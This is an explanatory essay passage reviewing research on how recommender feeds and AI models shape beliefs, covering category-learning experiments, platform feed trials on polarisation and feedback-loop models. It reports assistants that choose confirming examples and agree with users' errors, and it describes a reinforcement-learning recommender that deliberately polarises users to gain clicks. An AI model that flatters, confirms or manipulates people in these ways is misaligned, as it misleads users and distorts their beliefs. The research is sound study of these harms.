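A participant who had uncovered brightness in nine of the first ten trials would therefore have a value of 10 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.83 for brightness. The algorithm combined this profile with the features of each of 32 aliens to predict how many features the participant would uncover. It then drew the next alien from the twelve with the highest predictions, giving better odds to those with higher predictions. YouTube's system selected videos a person would probably watch, and this one selected aliens a person would probably click on a lot, but neither based its selection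 on what the person still needed to learn.

The study compared five groups. The control group saw all eight categories equally often and had instructions to uncover every feature. The self-directed group chose what to study. The algorithm chose the aliens for the three personalised groups, and for one of these it also uncovered the features in order, starting with those the participant had looked at most.

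People in the personalised groups saw a narrower range of aliens. In the two category arrangements covered in the main article, 109 of the 120 people in these groups missed at least one of the eight categories entirely. They also looked at fewer features, and Dolan reports that their focus narrowed further as the session went on. For the number of features, the self-directed group is a better comparison than the control group, which was told to uncover everything. People in the self-directed group could have ignored whatever they liked, but they spread their attention quite evenly over the categories and features. Following their own interests therefore doesn't seem to always narrow what people look at.

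On the new aliens, the personalised groups made more errors than the control group, but the strength of the evidence depends on how one counts errors. Bahg and colleagues mainly used a measure that takes into account which categories people mixed up. They compared groups using Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit a difference between two groups than no difference. On the main measure the factors ran from about 4 to 30, which is moderate to strong evidence of a distorted picture of the categories. For the plain share of correct answers they ran from 1.4 to 10, and in one of the two arrangements none was above 2.2, which is weak evidence. The self-directed group did about as well as the control group on both measures.

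Other parts of the study gave the hypothesis less support. When participants judged whether two aliens belonged to the same category, the researchers found no clear sign that personalisation had distorted their answers, and a few comparisons suggested it made no difference. The researchers also tried a third arrangement of the categories, but even the control group kept confusing neighbouring ones. They concluded that they had not controlled the task's difficulty and left that arrangement out of the main article.

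Many test aliens came from categories that a participant had never seen. A sensible participant would have chosen an unfamiliar category label, or at least reported low confidence. According to The Debrief's *Personalization Algorithms Are Quietly Changing How Your Brain Learns, New Study Warns*, people in the personalised groups rarely chose an unfamiliar label. They put the alien into a category they knew, and their confidence went up as their accuracy went down. This pattern came from an exploratory look at the trends, so it needs replication before anyone relies on its exact shape.

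In *The effects of personalization on category learning*, a 2022 conference paper on a similar experiment, Bahg, Day and colleagues offered a possible explanation based on a model of how people learn categories. When they fitted the model, they found that confidence rises if learners assume that the features they haven't seen resemble those they have. Suppose a participant habitually checks only brightness and curvature. A new alien that matches a familiar category on both looks like a clear case, so the participant never uncovers the orientation, which would have shown that it belongs to a different category. People can make this mistake without any wish to prove themselves right. *How personalization guides (or distorts) learning*, an earlier simulation, found that a personalised sequence could mislead even a simulated learner whose only goal was to learn.

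The cyclist's mistake is slightly different, because she gives too much weight to posts she has read, while the alien learners draw conclusions about things they haven't looked at. But both assume that what they haven't seen is much like what they have, and neither gets any signal that something is missing.

Because the alien task was neutral, the result can't come from politics or wounded pride, the usual explanations for stubborn false beliefs. But participants also had no background knowledge to draw on, so the result may not fully apply to feeds. A viewer whose recommendations are all horror films still knows that comedies exist, and would not classify the first comedy they saw as horror. The effect should be greatest where people start with no knowledge of a subject. The Debrief quotes Turner worrying about such a case, a child trying to learn about the world from algorithms built to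 increase consumption.

The session was also short, and it is hard to say how longer use would change the result. Years of use could narrow a person's knowledge much further, or they could bring chance encounters, conversations and mistakes that correct it. The participants could not ask anyone else or consult other sources.

The algorithm was far simpler than a commercial one. It chose from 32 items, used a linear rule rather than a deep neural network like YouTube's, and optimised only for clicks on features. Real platforms also add rules for variety, such as the component that spaces out similar posts on X, and these might weaken the effect. Dolan notes that an algorithm designed to maximise diversity might lead to different results. The study is good evidence that an engagement-seeking recommender can produce confident errors even when prior beliefs don't contribute. It doesn't measure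 how often this happens on YouTube, and finding out whether feeds shift political attitudes requires experiments on real platforms.

### Assistants that supply what the user expects

Even if the cyclist skips the feed and looks the question up, she still sees filtered evidence, because her own search terms help select it. Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people test an idea mainly by looking for cases that would fit it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes research showing that people who want to know about caffeine and health often search for "caffeine health risks" or "caffeine health benefits", depending on what they suspect. The search engine returns pages that match, and people don't notice or correct for the slant in their query.

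A search engine can return only pages that somebody has already written, but an AI assistant writes its answer after the user has told it what they think. Batista and Griffiths treat sycophancy as a way of selecting evidence, rather than as a matter of tone, such as praising a weak idea or caving in when the user objects. When a user voices a suspicion, a neutral assistant would ignore it and offer examples in the proportions in which they occur in the world. A sycophantic assistant instead offers the examples one would expect to find if the suspicion were true, and the user updates on them as if they were a representative sample.

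To see what follows, let *h* be any hypothesis, d₀ what the user already knows, *h*\* the hypothesis the user mentions and d₁ the example that comes back. Assume that users mention each hypothesis as often as they find it probable. Averaged over users and examples, the probability they give to *h* after the exchange is

∫ p(d₁|*h*) p(*h*|d₀) × [Σ p(d₁|*h*\*) p(*h*\*|d₀)] ÷ [Σ p(d₁|*h*′) p(*h*′|d₀)] dd₁ = p(*h*|d₀)

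The first bracket is the probability that the assistant produces the example d₁. The second is the probability that the user, before asking, would have given to coming across it. They are the same sum, so they cancel, leaving the probability the user started with. On average, users learn nothing from the conversation, because the assistant draws its examples from what they already expected.

Suppose a hundred people ask about the cycle lane. Half suspect that it works and half suspect that it doesn't. The assistant gives each person fifty examples, of which about thirty support that person's suspicion, as would be expected if it were correct. Each person ends up with odds of about 58 to 1 in favour of their own view. The group is still evenly split, but everyone is now nearly certain. Unfiltered examples would have moved nearly all of them towards the truth.

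In one respect this is worse than the feed. A reader who knew the feed's pass rates could still learn from it, because its posts came from people who had seen the road. In the model, the assistant's examples depend only on what the user said, so knowing how the assistant picks them would prevent overconfidence but wouldn't help the user find out whether the lane works.

Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to discover the rule, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they stated a hypothesis and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. Between rounds, an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them a new sequence.

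The researchers varied the assistant's instructions. If a participant thought the numbers had to go up by two, an assistant told to confirm hypotheses might offer 8, 10, 12. An assistant told to disconfirm them might offer 2, 8, 14, which also obeys the true rule but doesn't go up by two. Another assistant worked through a fixed list of random even numbers, regardless of what the participant thought. The default assistant ran the game with no instructions about which sequences to choose.

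| How the assistant chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To disconfirm the hypothesis | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the hypothesis | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions (default) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default assistant had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm. People who used it became a little more confident, and hardly any of them found the rule. People given random sequences found the rule five times as often, though 70% still failed. The confidence of those who failed must have fallen steeply for the average to drop as far as it did. This was useful, because most of them had the wrong answer and now had good reason to doubt it.

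Every sequence in the confirming condition was a correct example of the rule, so a fact-checker would have found no errors in the numbers. Yet people became more confident in a wrong idea. Checking an assistant for false statements, which is how people usually look for errors in AI, would miss this.

The results are less clear-cut than the theory. The difference in discovery between the confirming and disconfirming assistants could easily be chance. The difference between the default assistant and random numbers was statistically clear, but the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. Of the participants given random numbers, 16.1% dropped out before giving a final rating, compared with 1.8% of those given the confirming assistant, which may have distorted the figures for average confidence. Participants also saw only two sequences after the first, so the experiment shows how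 quickly the effect can begin but little about how far it goes.

It is also debatable whether the default assistant was being sycophantic, although the reason for its choice of examples doesn't change the evidence users receive. A helpful tutor whose pupil proposes "goes up by two" might offer 8, 10, 12 just to illustrate the idea. Batista and Griffiths accept that the model may have treated a stated hypothesis as a request to verify it, and they list other possible causes, including training that rewards answers people rate highly. A fifth version of the assistant was told to praise participants and make them feel intelligent, but was given no instructions about sequences. Of its users, 11.8% found the rule, which is no lower than the figure for the default assistant. So praise may affect discovery less than the choice of examples does, and an assistant could stop gushing but still choose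 examples in the same way.

The puzzle is abstract and nobody had a stake in it. People's views on politics or a quarrel between friends would be harder to shift, but the assistant might also be less likely to say anything that could offend them. Users sometimes want agreement, as when a novelist asks for more similar scenes. Agreement does harm when someone asks for a second opinion and the assistant only repeats the view they already hold.

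Tests of earlier models suggest that they often agreed with users' errors, though the rates varied widely. Batista and Griffiths cite a 2025 study of seven model families in which, when a user plainly stated a wrong answer, models agreed 63.7% of the time on average, with a range from 46.6% to 95.1%. In another 2025 study, models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. People also tend to rate sycophantic answers more highly, which may affect whether they return to the model.

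In all these cases the user has revealed a view during the conversation, which a careful user can avoid doing. The cyclist, for example, can ask "What effect did the lane have on accidents?" without saying what answer she hopes for. This protects her less if the assistant remembers earlier conversations or keeps a profile of her. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, agents cited sources that matched users' party affiliations, which suggests that a profile can influence the choice of evidence, although citing congenial sources is not the same as agreeing with a mistake. An assistant with a record that she cycles to work could favour studies that support cycle lanes, however neutrally she asked. She would then have less reason to suspect bias, because she had worded the question neutrally.

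## What experiments on real platforms find about beliefs

Whether a feed changes people's political beliefs depends on what it shows them and how they interpret it. Researchers can measure exposure, meaning what the feed shows, without surveying anyone. To measure a change in belief, they need to randomly assign real people to different feeds and then survey them. People often mistake evidence about exposure for evidence about belief. For example, Epstein and colleagues found that what X's feed shows users conflicts with their values, but they did not find out whether anyone's values had changed.

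### What automated accounts can show

In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) measured exposure with 68 automated accounts that posed as young adults in the United States. They gave each account a topic (the flat-earth theory, vaccination, climate change or US politics) and gave nearly all of them a position on it. Most accounts also had an interest in cooking, as a neutral comparison.

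To build up a history, an account searched TikTok for its topic and found 25 videos that took its side. It watched each one to the end, liked it and bookmarked it. A day later, it began scrolling through its For You page for about an hour a day, in most cases for 15 days. A language model, GPT-4.1, used each video's description and audio transcript to judge whether the video matched the account's interests. The account watched, liked and bookmarked the videos that matched and skipped the rest after a second or two.

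The feeds adapted quickly, but not always to the divisive topic. For accounts that started with both cooking and a divisive topic, about 70% of videos soon matched their interests, but nearly all of the matching videos were about cooking. Another 32 accounts started with a divisive topic alone and watched cooking videos only when TikTok offered them. The eight interested in US politics came across 5,117 videos about it, compared with 735 for the flat earth, 126 for vaccines and six for climate change. Popularity alone doesn't seem to explain the gap, since vaccine hashtags are about as widely used as US politics hashtags.

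Accounts that took a side in US politics mostly got videos from that side, and the balance stayed steady over the 15 days. Four more accounts watched both left-leaning and right-leaning videos, and TikTok showed them far more from the left than from the right. Earlier audits, from around the 2024 election, had found that TikTok favoured right-leaning videos. Pecher and colleagues think events in the news may partly explain their result, so an audit like this is better evidence about TikTok in a particular month than about TikTok in general.

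The audit can't show how such feeds affect beliefs, because the researchers gave each account an opinion at the start and GPT-4.1 applied that same opinion to every video until the end. A person who watched flat-earth videos for two weeks might come to believe them, get bored or treat them as comedy, and might then start skipping them, which would change the feed. The accounts also liked and bookmarked everything that matched, which is a stronger signal than most people send, and TikTok may treat new accounts differently from old ones.

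### Turning the ranking off

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, directly tested how feed ranking affects beliefs. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of consenting users a chronological feed for three months and left the others with the usual ranked feed. The researchers expected the chronological feed to reduce polarisation, according to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*.

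The chronological feed greatly changed what people saw but did not measurably change their beliefs. People who had it spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political content and more untrustworthy content. On Facebook they also saw fewer uncivil posts, and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Guess and colleagues found no significant difference in political knowledge, in how far apart people stood on issues, or in affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one.

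Related experiments in the same project also found that people's attitudes did not change when they saw fewer posts from politically like-minded sources or fewer reshared posts, according to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, a Niskanen Center podcast episode with the political scientist Andrew Guess. Yet the project found a clear split in exposure, with many political news links reaching mainly conservatives or mainly liberals, as UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023) reports. A study that measured only exposure could easily have reported a filter bubble and assumed that it affected people's beliefs.

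Meta's involvement invites suspicion, but the project's terms limited its influence. According to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor findings.

The more serious dispute is about what Meta did to the ranked feed during the experiment. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that the company introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud after the election. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, which altered the feed they used as their comparison.

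Guess and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% in the period when the changes may have applied. If the changes caused that whole fall and applied throughout the experiment, the untrustworthy share in the ordinary ranked feed would have been about 22% lower than in the chronological feed (59.1 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 78%), instead of 41% lower. This estimate is rough because the changes covered only part of the experiment and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently.

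The finding about attitudes still holds for that autumn, because random assignment gave a fair comparison between the chronological feed and the ranked feed Meta was running at the time. But the ranked feed probably contained less untrustworthy content than usual, so the difference in exposure to such content between the chronological group and everyone else may have been larger than in a normal year. If untrustworthy content polarises people, the extra exposure could have cancelled out a benefit from seeing fewer uncivil posts. Nobody has shown that this happened, but the possibility means that the same experiment might find an effect in another year.

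### Turning the ranking on

The Meta experiment removed the ranked feed for people who already had it. If the feed had shaped their opinions earlier, three months without it might not undo that. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested both switching the ranked feed on and switching it off in the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation.

The final sample was 4,965 active users of X in the United States. Before the study, 76% used the algorithmic For You feed and 24% used the chronological Following feed. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. To find the effect of turning the algorithm on, they compared chronological users who had to switch to the algorithmic feed with those who stayed on the chronological one. They made the same comparison among algorithmic users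 to find the effect of turning it off.

The table gives the effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary. In the first four rows, a positive number means a shift in the direction the researchers counted as conservative.

| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| All attitudes to policy and current news | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 |
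| Belief that investigating Donald Trump is unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 |

Turning the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome in the table except partisanship and affective polarisation, while turning it off had no significant effect on any outcome.

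The estimated shift in combined attitudes was 0.12 standard deviations, which would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.21, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. Among people who switched to the algorithm, 25.2% thought the investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

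A small sample doesn't explain why turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect, because that comparison included three times as many people as the one that found the original shift. The published estimate and P value imply a confidence interval of about −0.03 to 0.06. A full reversal of the original shift would be −0.12, well outside that interval.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, while liberal posts made up 33.0% and 32.0%, respectively. Posts from political activists were more common in the algorithmic feed, and posts from news organisations were less common, at 11.3% compared with 26.7% in the chronological feed.

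People who switched to the algorithm also began to follow more conservative activists. By the end, the chronological feeds they would see if they turned the algorithm off held 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. Turning the algorithm off doesn't unfollow anyone, so long-time users would keep seeing accounts they had found through it, and their opinions might not change.

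This explanation fits the data, but the experiment didn't test it separately, because it didn't randomly assign people new accounts to follow. The change in following was also modest. Among those who shared their account names, 11.7% of people who switched followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed. That 3.7-point difference probably can't account for all of the shift in opinion, although some people may have added several such accounts. Opinions might also last simply because people who have changed their minds don't usually change them back when they stop hearing the argument.

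Some participants in the study did not keep to their assigned feed, but this would normally hide an effect rather than create one, because it makes the groups more alike. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time, and 89% of those who ran the extension were on the correct one.

Dropouts could bias the result more, for example if people left because they disliked their new feed. About 22% of participants didn't complete the final survey. Dropout rates were almost identical for the two assigned feeds but slightly higher among people who had to switch feeds (22.7%) than among those who didn't (20.9%). The researchers calculated Lee bounds, which give the smallest and largest effects consistent with the uneven dropout, and concluded that dropouts don't explain the result.

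The small number of people behind the main finding is a bigger concern. The effect of turning the algorithm on was measured only in the 1,206 participants who began on the chronological feed. Democrats' views hardly changed, so the effect seems to come mainly from Republicans and Independents, but the researchers say their sample is too small to test such differences reliably. If the 2,659 participants who weren't Democrats chose the chronological feed at the same rate as everyone else, only about 650 of them began on it, and about half of those switched to the algorithmic feed.

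Those 1,206 people had also chosen a feed that wasn't X's default. They were older and better educated than the rest and more often used X for hard news. Giving more weight to those who resembled the algorithmic users left the results much the same, but reweighting can't correct for traits the survey didn't measure, such as a wish for control. Part of the asymmetry could therefore reflect differences between the two groups rather than the direction of the switch.

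The shift toward conservative positions may be specific to its time and place. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi attributes the shift to a system that promotes whatever political content is most engaging, which in this setting was conservative. If he is right, a similar algorithm could move opinion to the left in another country.

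### Changing what the ranking favours

Replacing a ranked feed with a chronological one changes many things at once. Other researchers have kept a ranked feed and changed what it favours. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a copy of YouTube, with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage and recommendations drawn from YouTube's own. They ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total.

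In three of the experiments, participants watched a first video and then picked each next video from four recommendations. For some participants, three of the four took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for the others the recommendations were evenly split. People watched up to five videos, for 23 minutes on average.

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. The share of liberal videos in what they watched rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 among conservatives. Opinions hardly moved, except for two shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, both among people who had seen conservative videos first. A shift of 0.04 would result if 16% of people moved one step on every five-point question.

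Moderates' opinions did respond to which side the first video took, so the survey could detect persuasion. The fourth experiment showed people fixed sequences of videos, some of which became increasingly extreme, and also found no substantial effect. One session of slanted recommendations is therefore unlikely to radicalise a typical viewer. Liu and colleagues stress that they can't rule out effects from years of viewing or on a small, vulnerable minority.

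A ranking can also promote or demote hostility, whichever side it comes from. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues rearranged the For You feeds of X users during the 2024 election campaign (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025). A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship, and flagged posts that expressed at least four. After three days with unaltered feeds, a browser extension moved flagged posts down the feed for some people and added more of them for others for a week, while control groups' feeds stayed unaltered.

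The 1,256 people who finished the study rated the opposing party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer hostile posts rated it 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, and those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are uncertain, with intervals from almost nothing to more than 4 degrees. But the two effects went in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. About three-quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so the study can't show how long the change lasts.

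In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives for six months across Facebook, Reddit and X. One alternative promoted compassionate and well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage, and another added news from credible outlets across the political spectrum. On average across the five alternatives, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's feelings about the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees.

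That is a small effect, and polarisation was one of ten outcomes the researchers planned to test. Seven of the ten, including well-being and knowledge of the news, showed no significant change. Even the feed with added news reduced polarisation without leaving people measurably better informed. The extension worked only on desktop computers, and most people use social media mainly on their phones, so the effect might be larger if a platform made the same changes on every device.

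### Why the results differ

| Study | Platform and period | Change to the feed | Duration | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Ranked to chronological | 3 months | None detected |
| Liu and colleagues | Copy of YouTube, 2021–2024 | Slanted instead of balanced recommendations | About 23 minutes | None or very small |
| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Chronological to ranked | 7 weeks | Conservative shift on policy and news, none on affective polarisation |
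| Gauthier and colleagues | X, 2023 | Ranked to chronological | 7 weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X, 2024 | Hostile posts moved up or down | 7 days | Feelings about the other party changed by 2 to 2.5 degrees |
| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–2025 | Five alternative rankings | 6 months | Gap in feelings narrowed by 1.5 degrees |

Turning the algorithm off had no measurable effect on X or on Meta's platforms, so the results agree where the two experiments made the same change. X could still be unusual, since people use it for politics more than they use most other social media. Gauthier and colleagues say that researchers still need to test what happens when other platforms turn ranking on, which would show whether it is.

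The direction of the switch is a better explanation. Gauthier and colleagues used the same platform, weeks and survey questions for both directions, and opinions changed after only one of the two switches. They also note that when people left Facebook in a 2018 experiment, political polarisation fell. This fits their explanation, because leaving removes the followed accounts as well as the ranking, but it also removes everything else on Facebook. A cleaner test would assign people to a feed at random when they first join a platform, before the algorithm or their own choice of settings has had any influence.

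Results also depend on what researchers measure. Opinions about a current war or investigation are probably easier to change than loyalty to a party. In Bahg and colleagues' experiment, people quickly formed confident errors about aliens, an extreme case of an unfamiliar subject. But feelings about the other party can change too. Piccardi and colleagues changed them within a week by moving particular posts. Switching between ranked and chronological feeds may not change those feelings because its effects partly cancel out, as may have happened on Facebook.

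Some of the disagreement may only reflect differences in precision. For partisanship and affective polarisation, the figures from Gauthier and colleagues imply an interval of about −0.04 to 0.03 standard deviations for the effect of turning the algorithm on. An effect of 0.027, which Stray and colleagues found, would fit inside that interval, so the two results could both be correct, although the studies used somewhat different measures.

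Duration alone explains little of the difference in results, since one experiment found an effect after seven days and another found none after three months. Liu and colleagues may have found so little because their sessions were short, though they reply that the typical persuasion experiment in a leading journal exposes people to its material for less than two minutes. All of these experiments were far shorter than the years that people spend using a feed.

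Results may also depend on the month. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a switch from X's algorithmic feed to a chronological one and found that the switch increased engagement in about a third of the months. The simulation measured engagement, not belief, but it suggests that seven weeks in 2023 may not be typical.

### Effects on what people post

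All these experiments compare people who see different selections from much the same pool of posts. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (*Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*) that ranking also changes the pool. Ranking gives some messages more reach than others, and as people who post learn which ones spread, the information available to everyone gradually changes.

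An experiment on individuals misses the effect of ranking on what people post, because both groups see the changed posts. Suppose a local politician learns that angry posts about cycle lanes reach ten times as many people as calm ones, and stops writing the calm ones. A cyclist who follows the politician will see the angry posts even if her feed is chronological. Comparing her with a neighbour who uses the ranked feed would measure only the effect of selecting and ordering the politician's posts. The chronological users in the X experiment were likewise reading posts by people whose audience mostly used the algorithmic feed.

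The experiments are therefore compatible with ranking having a large effect on public debate or none, so the argument needs other evidence. Some comes from Facebook's researchers, who warned about outrage after the company changed its feed in 2018. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) examined an earlier change, in June 2016, when Facebook gave priority to posts from friends and family. The political share of posts in people's feeds didn't change significantly for two years, but then rose by as much as 9.1% after four years, as pages produced more political content.

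One would expect a slow rise if people who post take time to learn what a new ranking promotes. But many other events in American politics between 2016 and 2020 could also have made pages more political, and it is hard to separate their effects from those of the ranking.

Stray and colleagues expect that if a platform ranked constructive posts higher for everyone, journalists and politicians would have a reason to write more of them, and polarisation might fall further than it did in their experiment. A platform could test this by changing the ranking for whole communities, including the people who write the posts, and comparing them with communities where the ranking stayed the same. Outside researchers can't run that test with a browser extension.

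## How recommendations change tastes and self-understanding

After the cyclist spends a month replying to posts about menacing cyclists, her history makes her look like someone who enjoys arguing about traffic. But she could reply only to posts that her feed showed her, and it showed her those posts because she had replied to a few like them before. She might have spent just as long on posts about gardening if any had appeared. The system uses this history to predict what she wants, which creates a feedback loop in which it learns from choices that its own earlier selections shaped.

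Many recommenders ignore the effect of their recommendations on users' tastes. Matrix factorisation, for example, assumes that each user's tastes stay the same. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses another system that treats tastes as fixed even though its recommendations change them. Under some conditions, the system still learned what its users liked. But versions that stuck closely to recommendations that had worked before could polarise users' tastes.

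### Making users more alike

The loop can cause problems even if nobody's tastes change. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. In each round, every user chose one item, based on a good but imperfect idea of what they would enjoy and on the item's position in their list. They compared four common kinds of recommender with a random one and with an ideal one that had perfect information about what each user would enjoy.

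To measure how alike users had become, the researchers paired each user with the one the system considered most similar. They then divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one of them had chosen. If two users each chose ten items, five of them the same, the result is 5 ÷ 15, or about 0.33.

When the researchers trained each system once, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, and the difference then faded. When they retrained the systems after every round on all the choices so far, the difference kept growing for every system except the random one. Users got no matching increase in enjoyment. Those who did worst compared with the ideal recommender had generally become most like their nearest neighbour, which suggests the system was steering them towards other people's favourites.

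The result depends heavily on how one measures similarity. When Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) reproduced the simulation in *Simulation as Experiment*, they at first paired users by their true tastes instead of the system's estimates, a difference of one line of code. With this pairing, matrix factorisation and one other system made users less alike than the ideal recommender did. Both ways of pairing users are reasonable, so the simulation is weak evidence that real recommenders make people too similar.

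Winecoff and colleagues also describe a simulation in which recommendations kept each person's choices from narrowing but made different people's choices more alike. Both effects would occur if, for example, everyone listened to more kinds of music than before, but to the same kinds as everyone else.

### How far a repeated recommendation moves someone

To study changes in what people think or like, researchers need a model in which recommendations can move them. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, represent an opinion, or a taste, as a number from −1 to 1. Each time the user clicks on a recommendation, the opinion becomes a mixture:

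next opinion = a × original opinion + b × current opinion + (1 − a − b) × recommendation

The original opinion stands for whatever keeps drawing a person back to where they started, such as their upbringing or their friends. Suppose the system keeps making the same recommendation and the user always clicks. The opinion stops moving when the next opinion equals the current one. Solving for that point gives

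final opinion = h × original opinion + (1 − h) × recommendation, where h = a ÷ (1 − b)

Suppose the cyclist starts at 0.2, mildly in favour of cycle lanes, and her feed keeps showing her posts at 0.8. Let a be 0.2 and b be 0.6, which leaves 0.2 for the recommendation. Then h = 0.2 ÷ 0.4 = 0.5, and her opinion settles at 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5. It is 0.32 after one post, 0.392 after two and about 0.435 after three, and each post closes 40% of the remaining distance.

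She ends up halfway because her original opinion and the recommendation have equal weight. The weight on her current opinion only affects how long she takes to get there. If her original opinion had no weight, she would end up at 0.8. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh assume that a is at least as large as b, which isn't true in this example, but the limit holds whenever b is less than 1. In their model, users can also limit the drift by clicking less.

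In this model, a recommendation changes a user's opinion only if it differs from what she already thinks. If her opinion is at 0.2 and the feed shows her only posts at 0.2, she stays at 0.2. A system that matched people's opinions perfectly would therefore leave those opinions unchanged. Real systems can't match perfectly, partly because they can recommend only what people have made.

*The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2019) models users whose opinions follow the same kind of rule, but in an extreme case where every news article is either fully for or fully against something. Users also have a confirmation bias, meaning that they prefer articles that agree with them. The chance of a click is ½ + ½ × opinion × position, where position is 1 for a favourable article and −1 for an unfavourable one. A user with an opinion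 of 0.3 clicks on 65% of favourable articles and 35% of unfavourable ones. The recommender tracks which side gets the higher click rate and shows that side 95% of the time.

Consider a user who starts at 0.3, with weights of 0.15 on the original opinion, 0.70 on the current one and 0.15 on the article. The formulas give these long-run averages:

| What the user sees | Opinion | Articles clicked |
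|---|---|---|
| Both sides equally, at random | 0.15 | 50% |
| Mostly favourable articles | 0.60 | 77% |
| Mostly unfavourable articles | −0.30 | 63.5% |

The same user can end up in either of the last two rows, because a few chance clicks early on can decide which side the recommender favours. In most of the simulations, users' opinions became more extreme. Users with more extreme opinions also clicked more, so the recommender did better by its own measure as opinions shifted in that direction.

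In this model, users' confirmation bias affects their opinions only because the recommender uses their clicks to choose what to show next. It doesn't distort how they absorb the news, because they take in every headline whether or not they click on it. Adding randomness weakens the effect but reduces clicks. If the recommender showed the less popular side 25% of the time instead of 5%, the user in the second row would settle at 0.40 instead of 0.60 and click on 60% of articles instead of 77%.

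### When changing the user pays

Rossi and colleagues' recommender makes opinions more extreme just by repeating what has worked, without planning ahead. Other recommenders use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over a long series of steps. Such a system can get more reward overall by giving up clicks now if this makes the user easier to please later.

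*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) tested this with five simulated users and three news sources, one left-wing, one centrist and one right-wing. The system made 30 recommendations to a user and earned a reward for each click. At the start, the "strong left" user had a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. The researchers also built in a polarising effect, so that seeing articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance.

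By a rough calculation, showing this user right-wing articles first could bring more clicks overall. Thirty left-wing articles at a 40% click rate would bring 12 clicks. If ten right-wing articles were enough to push the user to the limit, those ten would bring one click and the next twenty left-wing articles, at 75%, would bring 15, for a total of 16. A system designed to maximise clicks over all thirty articles would therefore start with the right-wing ones, while a system designed to maximise only the next click would never show them.

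The trained system did much the same. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user's politics. It then showed mostly right-wing articles, despite their low click rate, and later gained clicks from the resulting polarisation. It used similar strategies on every user except the centrist.

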